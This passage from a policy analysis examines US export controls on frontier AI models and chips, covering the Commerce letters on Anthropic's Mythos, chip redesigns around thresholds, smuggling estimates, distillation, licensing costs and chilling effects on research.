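Anthropic negotiated with officials almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. Over 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

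The exemption did not cover Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first. That order makes sense for a control based on users, because officials can assess a hundred named organisations but not the general public. For the public, they had to rely on the safeguards.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. In a letter of 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. S&P Global describes the reversal as partial, which matches the letter of 26 June but not the letter of 30 June.

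Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by a law firm that represented a customer in a suit over the order, sets out the three commitments that Anthropic made in return:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane notes that the letter gives no criteria for reimposing it and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. In its announcement that day, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more partners at home and abroad. Officials therefore kept some influence over who could use the model after the formal control ended.

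Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. Officials could use such a scale to explain when they would step in, although most of those drafting it are companies that would benefit from low scores.

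### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and a platform built on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes the company's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use the model. Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. According to Harvard Law Review, it also argued that Fable's answers were "informational materials", which a separate law on emergency economic powers protects from certain controls.

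Legion dropped the case once access returned, before the court ruled on anything. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, says in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Disputes over is-informed letters may often end like this. A developer losing sales has good reason to settle, and the government can remove a customer's grievance by withdrawing the letter. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions made under it from the usual statutory route for challenging federal agencies in court, so a challenger mostly has to show that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. No judge has ruled on whether the same two grounds are sufficient, and Commerce could cite them again in a letter to another developer.

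### The voluntary review and the August deadline

Ten days before the first letter, President Trump had signed an executive order meant to handle such cases by agreement. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

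The order states that this section doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The letter to Anthropic didn't technically contradict that, because Commerce relied on older powers that the order left intact. But developers had been told to expect a voluntary review, and ten days later Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it kept serving foreign users without a licence.

OpenAI released its next model more cautiously. On 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. In its announcement, quoted by Mayer Brown, OpenAI called this a "short-term step" at the government's request and said that broader release should follow within weeks. The government seems to have achieved this just by asking. At the July hearing, a member asked Kessler whether the government could compel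 the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler said that BIS has "tools at our disposal" against laboratories that don't follow the executive order's path, and that the companies now know this.

On 3 August, the White House said it had completed the framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials wouldn't say what it contained or when companies would start using it, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The administration still hadn't released the framework by 12 August, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

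The executive order also classifies the threshold for covered models, and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A secret threshold could still make the government's decisions more consistent, because officials would measure each model against the same standard. But it doesn't provide the advance certainty that Kaplow valued in rules. A developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered, and a customer deciding whether to build a product on that model may have no way to find out.

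## Which controls are easier to evade?

People evade export controls mainly by redesigning a product so that the control no longer covers it, hiding its recipient or intended use, or getting the same capability elsewhere. Control lists are especially vulnerable to redesign, and end-use controls to concealment. Nobody has enforced a control on model weights for long enough to produce much evidence of evasion, so most of the evidence concerns advanced chips, which the United States has restricted since October 2022.

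### Designing below the threshold

The 2022 rule required a licence to sell a chip to China if the chip reached a computing-speed score of 4,800, the same score the American list uses now, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. A chip reaches that score with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit ones. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, gives the first figure as the threshold and eeNews Europe gives the second, and both are correct.

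Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its interconnect, the link to other chips, runs at 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 was therefore 4% over the first limit and exactly at the second. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but had an interconnect of 400 gigabytes per second. The Express Tribune reported a company spokesperson's statement that the A800 "meets the US Government's clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit.

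Nvidia broke no law. A threshold permits sales of anything below it, so the fault lay in where the threshold was set. CSIS explains that the interconnect condition was meant to limit the rule to chips for large data centres and exclude those in video-game consoles. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, so a slower link slows training, but programmers can avoid part of the delay by having the chips calculate while data is in transit. According to CSET, BIS came to believe that chips like the A800 could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

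In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect condition, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough to restrict a chip. It also restricted chips that scored 1,600 or more if their performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was at least 5.92. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the density test stops a seller from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones of the same total computing power. If Nvidia had cut the A100 design in half, each half would have scored only 2,496 but would still have been restricted, because its density would have been about 6.0.

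| Chip | Processing score | Interconnect, GB per second | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Restricted |
| Half an A100 (hypothetical) | 2,496 | 600 | 6.0 | Free | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

Nvidia made the H20 in response to the 2023 rule, in which BIS added a lower band of chips that sellers had to notify it about before exporting them to China. According to Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter, the band started at a score of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 scores 2,368 and has a density of 2.9, so it falls just below the first threshold on score and the second on density. It calculates far more slowly than Nvidia's best chips, but its fast memory makes it good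 at running trained models.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. Together, those chips had about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s, the A100's successor. The government told Nvidia about the new requirement directly, before it changed the list. It had done something similar in 2022, when it wrote to Nvidia and its competitor AMD some weeks before publishing the October rule. Such an "is-informed" letter can stop sales of a redesigned chip at once, whereas the list revision that restricted the A800 took a year.

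If an entry covers only items that meet all of its conditions, an exporter can escape it by failing whichever condition is easiest to fail. The 2020 entry for satellite-image software was an extreme case. China's draft catalogue covers a model that meets any one of several tests, which makes it more like the 2023 chip rule and harder to escape. But a limit on training compute is easier to stay under than a limit on chips. Nvidia had to put a new product into production, while an AI developer only has to stop a training run early. A model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations has had 5% less training compute than one at the 10^26 threshold and is probably almost as capable.

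Developers have less reason to redesign their products around controls than Nvidia had. Nvidia makes money by selling chips in China, and the H20 shows how much it stood to lose. A company with an unpublished frontier model earns its money by selling access while keeping the weights private. Redesign is more likely to matter for firms that install models on customers' own servers, because the sale includes the weights.

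### Hiding the buyer

In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. This was an end-user control, so other Chinese buyers could still get the same processors. CSIS reports that direct sales to the military ended, but shell companies bought Xeons for it, and the university went on to build more of the world's leading supercomputers with the banned chips. CSIS calls the policy "completely ineffective" at stopping indirect sales. The evidence is the finished machines, which don't show whether the university paid more or waited longer as a result of the control.

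CSIS reads the October 2022 rule as an admission that this approach had failed. If American officials couldn't separate military buyers from civilian ones, the only workable policy was to restrict sales to the whole country. It then became pointless for a front company in China to pose as a civilian business, and it had to appear to be outside China or buy from somebody who was. A list with a destination rule therefore still depends on buyers telling the truth about where the goods are going.

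The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate how many controlled AI chips are smuggled into China. CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds that year, or plausibly the low thousands. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the figure for 2024 at around 140,000, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Some of that increase must be real, but some probably reflects better information.

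The 2025 figure comes from a CNAS simulation. CNAS assumed that chips travel either through small orders that shell companies place with resellers in third countries or through large orders that cloud companies acting as fronts place with manufacturers. For each route, it set plausible ranges for quantities such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders, using reported cases where it could. A computer then drew values from these ranges many times and added up the chips each time. The median result was 140,000 chips, few of which correspond to a documented case.

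CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed to have implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls this data patchy and likely unreliable, since sellers can exaggerate or advertise the same goods twice, but the total is of the same order of magnitude as the simulation's estimate. In the simulation's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the computing power China acquired for training in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%.

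Epoch AI's later estimate, which runs through the end of 2025, is higher, at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of all China's AI computing power. Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on evidence about chips leaving legitimate supply chains, with a median of about 530,000, and one based on evidence about the Chinese resale market, with a median of about 700,000. The two aren't fully independent, because some cases appear in both sets of evidence and the resale model draws on CNAS's work.

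### What the known cases leave out

The biggest uncertainty in Epoch AI's work is how much smuggling goes undetected. Its known cases of diverted or missing chips add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If investigators have found 80% of the smuggling, the total is about 350,000, and if they have found 10%, it is 2.8 million. Epoch AI considers both rates possible and takes 25% as its median, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its final range is lower than this division suggests because it discounts for false allegations and for diverted chips that never reached China.

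Two cases make up about nine tenths of the known total. In one, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a company that passed most of it on to China, but they specify only $510 million of servers that reached China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the roughly 50,000 missing chips went to China.

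These cases have since become more closely linked. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), published on 8 December, announced new charges in a case that prosecutors first brought in March. They now allege diversion to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, among others. Epoch AI had treated Megaspeed and the company in the Supermicro indictment as separate. If the same servers appear in both cases, Epoch AI's count of known chips is too high, but there would be stronger reason to think that Megaspeed's chips went to China. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

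Prosecutors have brought other cases in 2026. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a Californian technology company's owner in October. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) finds that five prosecutions share features including companies that appeared legitimate, false labels and transit through Southeast Asia. Such companies would have given a plausible business purpose to a seller who asked for one.

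Some Chinese companies may not have needed to conceal their chip purchases. After the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce its worldwide chip rule, it was unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia still needed a licence. Quartz (2026) discusses whether such firms had been able to acquire advanced chips in the meantime. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS said the 2023 licence requirement had applied all along, which Crowell & Moring (2026) describes as closing an ambiguity. A sale in that period could therefore have been unlawful even if it was made openly and well documented.

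Ownership creates a similar difficulty inside the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned American companies, some of which leased or resold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Selling a chip to a company in Texas is not an export, whoever owns the company. The later transfer can be an export, but the manufacturer is no longer involved by then.

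In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It now requires a licence to send them advanced chips, but companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The agency also said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and mentioned import restrictions as a possible response. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, connects the rule to scrutiny of Megaspeed, which reportedly made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia.

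Officials have twice responded to hidden buyers by extending the licence requirement to more places. In 2022 they extended it from certain Chinese users to all of China, and in 2026 to countries that chips pass through. Each extension reduces what exporters need to find out about their customers, but it also covers many more honest ones. Extending the requirement also doesn't give BIS more inspectors. CNAS estimated in 2025 that the profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double the agency's annual budget for export enforcement.

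### The priority list for Russia

The sanctions on Russia are a larger test of how far authorities can rely on judging the user. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others restricted exports to Russia of many kinds of electronics, and of almost anything for its armed forces. Western components kept turning up in Russian missiles and drones, often after passing through traders in third countries. Many were ordinary parts also used in civilian goods. If a distributor in Istanbul says a batch of microcontrollers is for washing machines, an exporter can't easily prove otherwise.

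In 2023 the authorities began publishing what became the Common High Priority List. It uses customs codes, the six-digit numbers that traders around the world put on shipping declarations, to identify goods that Russia needs for weapons. By February 2024 it had 50 codes, with four for integrated circuits in the top tier. A bank clerk or customs officer can check a code without understanding the product or knowing the buyer's purpose. Officials still had to judge users, but everyone could see from the list which transactions deserved a closer look. For example, BIS warned exporters about companies founded after the invasion that were buying listed goods.

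The Kyiv School of Economics' research institute estimated in January 2024 that Russia's imports of priority battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10% below their level before the sanctions. That figure probably understates the effect of the controls, because the war raised Russia's demand and nobody knows how much it would have imported without them. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) found that Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply after the sanctions began, which is consistent with traders sending goods to Russia through those countries.

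Controls that many people evade can still work like a heavy tax by raising the price of the goods. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the prices Chinese exporters charged Russia for controlled goods rose by nearly 90% between 2021 and 2024, compared with about 9% for other customers. If Russia's budget for components is limited, it can buy far fewer of them. Smuggled AI chips may sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI.

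### Getting the capability another way

A buyer who can't get an item may be able to manage without it. In 2016, a year after the Xeon ban, China's Sunway TaihuLight became the fastest supercomputer in the world using Chinese-designed processors. Its designers must have started before the ban, but the ban can only have strengthened the case for their work. AI developers were slower to switch. CNAS counted 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 whose training hardware was public, and only two of them had used Chinese chips.

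Renting chips in data centres abroad was easier than smuggling them. Epoch AI's estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers used this way, because American rules generally allowed it. A company could do all its training in Malaysia and bring home only the weights, without smuggling any chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's new control on data centres is meant to close this route (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

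For models, the main alternative is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. These answers provide worked examples of how to solve a problem, write a program or use a tool, which would otherwise take a great deal of expert labour or computing power to produce. The developer still needs a capable model of its own to train.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web (September 2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Reuters (November 2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Developers everywhere do use it, often to make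 small versions of their own models. It isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

It is harder to say how much distillation has helped. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side published a measurement, and both have an interest in the answer. If distillation is the main reason, American companies could protect their lead by policing their accounts better, but otherwise much of China's progress comes from talent, chips and research that account checks can't affect.

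A rough calculation slightly favours the more modest view. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, about 500 times as many. So little text can't have supplied most of what such a model knows. But developers use distilled answers mainly in the last stages of training, where a small amount of good material can make a large difference, so the ratio doesn't settle how much capability was copied.

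A control list that covers weights but not access, like the American entry or China's draft, does very little about distillation. An end-user control would first have to treat access as an export, and the developer would then have to work out who was behind each account. Fraudulent accounts defeat such checks the same way shell companies do. Unlike a chip seller, though, a developer can see how its product is used. Thousands of accounts sending similar questions around the clock look suspicious even if every name is false.

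### From chips to files and know-how

Evidence about chips applies only partly to model weights. Someone smuggling 10,000 chips has to get 10,000 objects across a border and find suppliers, shippers, electricity and space for them, while someone who wants a model needs only one copy of one file. Suppose that authorities stop three out of four attempts. About a quarter of the smuggled chips would arrive, so the control would still block most of them. With weights, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.75^*n*, which reaches 76% after five attempts, and a single success gives the recipient the whole model.

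Detecting smuggling after the event is also less useful for weights than for chips. Epoch AI notes that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. Investigators can then shut down a chip supply route that would have continued for years, but the first successful transfer of weights may be the only one. The price premium per copy also shrinks to almost nothing, because the recipient pays for the file once and can make as many copies as it likes.

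In other respects weights are easier to protect. Nvidia sells too many chips to track each one, whereas an unpublished frontier model may be stored only on the servers of its developer and a few cloud partners. There is no large network of resellers in which a false buyer could go unnoticed, and the developer has a strong incentive to protect the file. The large smuggling figures for chips therefore don't mean that frontier weights are leaking at a similar rate, but they do suggest that weights would be difficult to control once a developer had sold copies to hundreds of customers in many countries.

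Know-how leaves even fewer traces than smuggled chips. Investigators discovered chip smuggling from invoices, missing racks and open advertisements, which dealers could post because selling restricted chips is legal inside China. An engineer who explains a training method to a foreign company leaves no gap in anyone's inventory. Conversations and file transfers have no shipping declaration, so customs codes don't help either. If few cases were known, an official would still have very little idea how much know-how had got out.

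## What do the controls cost companies and licensing agencies?

Control lists take agencies more work to write than end-use controls but take exporters less work to follow, as Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards would suggest. Officials have to discuss each list entry with industry and other departments, and each exporter then classifies its own products, usually only once each. Officials can write an end-use control in a few sentences, but exporters then have to investigate every customer, sometimes long after the sale.

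### Who does the work

Writing control lists is slow. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, the agency identified 46 emerging and foundational technologies for control between August 2018 and September 2023, or about nine a year. All but one were multilateral controls. The exception, probably the entry for satellite-image software, expired in January 2023. BIS also spent time on technologies it decided not to control, such as brain-computer interfaces, on which it held a conference in February 2023.

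In fiscal 2023, BIS answered 3,700 requests from exporters to classify a product, taking 201 days on average. A frontier model stays at the frontier for about a year, so more than half of that time would pass before its developer got an answer. A control-list entry with a plain compute threshold avoids most of this delay, because the developer already knows how much compute it used.

The November 2026 rule on data centres puts more of the work on companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres, chip foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for indirect ownership by anyone in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Morrison Foerster notes that the control can apply to a company that had no part in the original export, and that it removes the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content.

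An even clearer case is the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) cites an estimate that this covered 20,000 more companies in China alone. Two years earlier, the whole Entity List had about 2,700 entries. Exporters had to find out who owned each buyer, because BIS didn't have to name the companies the rule added. BIS suspended the rule after a trade truce with China, and the suspension now runs through 10 January 2027.

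An is-informed letter probably takes the government less work than any other control, because BIS can skip the interagency review. The recipient carries nearly all the burden, as Anthropic did when it couldn't verify its users' nationality.

### Applications, delays and refusals

BIS processed 37,943 licence applications in fiscal 2023, taking 38 days on average. It approved 85%, returned 13% without action and refused 2%. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives a total of about 30,500 applications for calendar year 2025 and an average processing time of 62 days, up from 60 in 2024. Its account of licensing does not include a refusal rate.

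Slower work accounts for only part of the fall in volume. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing Impact of Reduced Licensing Requirements for Australia, UK, Official Says* (2025) reports that applications for Australia and the UK fell by about half in early 2025, after BIS relaxed its requirements.

The 2% refusal rate makes the system look more permissive than it is. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* points out that companies rarely go to the expense of applying when they expect a refusal. A company whose application is returned without action can't export either, unless no licence was needed.

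Exporters report much longer waits than the official average. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed exporters in early 2026 and got 31 substantive responses. Of those who gave review times, 56% reported an average above 180 days, and a third reported 300 days or more. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng 2026) surveyed 31 companies for the US-China Business Council that July. Two thirds had applications pending for at least three months, and 31% had some pending for one to two years.

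Both samples are small, and companies with complaints were probably more likely to respond. About two thirds of the CSIS respondents were also in the semiconductor industry, where applications are unusually sensitive. But the official average is also biased, because it counts only applications that BIS has finished. If BIS decides 90 applications in 40 days each and leaves 10 others undecided, its average is 40 days no matter how long those 10 wait. Several CSIS respondents thought BIS was holding applications for China at the last stage until its leadership settled on a policy.

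Exports to allies have slowed too. Chip licences for countries such as Canada, Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to Semiconductor Industry Association data reported in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). Britain's own licensing seems faster. The UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* reports that officials closed 66% of standard individual applications within 20 working days in early 2026, and 92% within 60. The British figures cover arms as well as dual-use items, so the comparison is rough.

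Deemed exports are harder to track because BIS has published separate statistics on these licences for 2018 to 2022, but its overall totals for 2023 and 2025 don't separate them. In Zheng's survey, seven of the 20 companies that answered the relevant question complained of delays to deemed-export licences, and some CSIS respondents described these delays as particularly long. These responses show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. While a company waits, it is usually paying an engineer who can't do part of the job, and it may also lose research and recruits.

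### The half-hour form

BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) estimates that the standard application form takes only 29.7 minutes to complete. At that rate, companies would have spent about 15,000 hours on all 30,500 applications in 2025, which is roughly a year's work for eight people.

Filling in the application form must account for only a small part of the cost of getting a licence. Before anyone can fill it in, someone has to establish what the product is, who owns the customer and what the customer plans to do with it. In the CSIS survey, 94% of companies had full-time export compliance staff, and 40% had hired consultants or lawyers to help them obtain licences. The survey also found that 20% were restructuring their business to avoid items covered by certain list entries.

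Small companies probably pay more per export, because a compliance officer costs about the same however many sales the company makes abroad. The evidence for this is thin, since 94% of the CSIS respondents had more than 500 employees. CSIS reports that several companies hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application, which a start-up is less able to do. The survey did not cover universities. By the end of fiscal 2023, BIS had assigned a special agent to each of 29 universities whose research it considered at higher risk, so it evidently expects them to need help, but their compliance costs remain unclear.

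### Staff, money and a list that stood still

BIS's licensing staff has not grown with its work. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, shows that BIS processed 24,782 applications in fiscal 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, a rise of 53%. The part of BIS that handles licensing and writes regulations had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, so the number of applications per position rose from about 114 to about 174. The Commerce Department as a whole has since lost roughly 20% of its staff, according to a letter of 29 July 2026 from Senator Warren, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

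Judging users also requires information that officials don't always share. BIS writes reports on how trustworthy particular foreign buyers are and keeps them on a classified website that few people in other departments can open. Energy Department officials told GAO that they sometimes didn't know a report existed. Some reviewers recommended refusing an application just to start the dispute process, where they would see more of the evidence.

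The Commerce Department's inspector general found BIS's approval process adequate for reducing the risk of improper exports to China (Commerce OIG, 2024). Auditors examined 76 of 17,801 approved applications and found none that broke the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. If they chose the 76 at random, the true rate of improper approvals could be as high as about 4%, or some 700 licences. The audit tested whether officials had followed the rules, which is easier to check than whether buyers kept their promises.

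The administration wants to spend more, mainly on enforcement. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked Congress to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. This would increase the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669, and its officials overseas from 25 to 65. BIS (2025) had reported that each officer handled 26 cases on average, plus 19 leads, which supports the case for more staff. Kessler requested only $11.7 million and 38 positions for the licensing side, and these would go to engineers whose technical assessments would support enforcement. If Congress agrees, BIS will catch more violators, but license applicants may wait about as long as before.

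Most of BIS's checks on foreign users also happen after export. Of the 1,840 end-use checks it completed in fiscal 2025, only 54 took place before shipment. Checking after export works better for machines, which an inspector may still be able to have moved, than for model weights.

Besides money, end-user controls need regular updates to the list of restricted users. Koren and Spicher found that BIS added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. It added none between October 2025 and at least the date of Warren's letter. Koren and Spicher connect this gap to the truce with China, after which Commerce paused export-control actions affecting the country. Smuggling networks keep changing names and intermediaries, so a list quickly becomes less useful if nobody updates it. Until BIS adds the new names, each exporter has to identify them separately.

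BIS has since resumed adding companies to the Entity List. On 23 November 2026 it filed a rule adding seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). They include Megaspeed, the cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't state that any took place.

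### One million accounts

Screening customers becomes expensive when very few of them are dangerous. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 foreign accounts, and 100 belong to diverters, people who will pass what they get to a prohibited user. Suppose also that its screen is good by most standards, flagging 90% of diverters and wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 diverters' accounts and 9,999 others.

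It flags 90 of the 100 diverters. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 accounts, or 9,999 innocent users. The share of flags that are right is therefore

90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

so the developer has to look into about 112 accounts for each diverter it finds. If each investigation takes two hours, that is about 20,000 hours, or ten people working for a year. If the developer instead asked BIS for a licence for every flagged account, one company's screen would add a third to the agency's annual caseload.

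Even a better screen that caught 90% of diverters would produce mostly false flags unless it wrongly flagged at most about one innocent user in 11,000. It is usually easier to screen fewer people, and a list can do this by singling out the transactions that matter most. It might cover only accounts with very high volumes or permission to fine-tune the model. Suppose 5,000 accounts meet that description, including 80 of the 100 diverters, because those 80 need heavy use. The last column of the table shows what happens if most of them learn the cutoff and stay below it.

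| | All accounts | Listed accounts | Listed accounts, after diverters adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts screened | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Diverters among them | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Diverters flagged | 90 | 72 | 18 |
| Innocent users flagged | 9,999 | 49 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 60% | 26% |
| Diverters missed, out of 100 | 10 | 28 | 82 |

Compared with the full screen, the list puts over 99% fewer innocent users under suspicion and at first misses only 18 more diverters. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a missed diverter can do. One with ordinary chat access and a volume limit might not be able to do much. But if a single diverter could take the model weights, even the ten that the full screen misses would be too many.

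The third column is less discouraging than it looks if the list covers something diverters need. Someone who needs a million answers for distillation then has to spend more time and effort collecting them through small accounts. But if the threshold is arbitrary, diverters can easily stay below it, and the developer ends up investigating mostly innocent heavy users.

### Do end-use controls spare harmless trade?

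Defenders of end-use controls can reply that these controls leave the great majority of exports alone, and the licensing figures partly support them. In fiscal 2023, American companies exported $8.5 billion of goods under a BIS licence, or 0.4% of all US exports, and another 0.9% under licence exceptions. Nearly 99% of exports by value needed neither. The old entry for model weights, which required a licence worldwide, would have exempted far less.

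The reply is right about licences but leaves out the cost of screening customers. When an exporter investigates a customer and finds nothing wrong, it files no application, so its work never appears in BIS's statistics. The 0.4% figure also describes the whole system, in which most goods need no licence because they aren't sensitive enough to be on the control list, so it can't show how little an end-use control would cost without a list.

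The cost of screening depends mostly on the number of customers. A developer that installs its model on the servers of 40 foreign companies could spend two working weeks screening each one, for a total of 3,200 hours, which is less than two people's work for a year. Spending half an hour on each of a million account holders would take 250 people a year.

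## Do the controls discourage legitimate research?

A researcher who can't tell whether a project needs an export licence may drop it, even if the law allows it. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful activity because they fear punishment or are unsure what the rules require. Controls also directly stop or delay research that does need a licence. Clearer wording can reduce the chilling effect but not this direct effect.

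Chilling effects are hard to measure because nobody keeps a record of papers that weren't written. Most of the evidence comes from people who sued, complained or answered a survey, and they have probably felt the effect more than their colleagues. Researchers also change topics for other reasons, such as funding, and those who have been scared off may prefer not to say so.

### Encryption and the professors

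In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. He had described it in a paper, in source code and in English instructions. According to the federal appeals court opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (9th Cir. 1999), the department answered that he needed a licence for all three. In June 1995, after he had sued, it explained that the paper wasn't restricted. By then, its earlier answer had discouraged him from publishing the paper for almost three years.

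Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to make a political point. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a fixed-size output that is hard to reverse. Snuffle showed how to build an encryption system out of any suitable hash function. The code took up less than four printed pages and couldn't encrypt anything until the user added a hash function.

In late 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's list. Exporting it then required a licence for every country except Canada. Commerce also withheld the usual exclusions for published software and fundamental research, and it counted posting a program online as an export unless the author prevented foreigners from accessing it. Source code needed a licence if it was on a floppy disk but not if it was printed.

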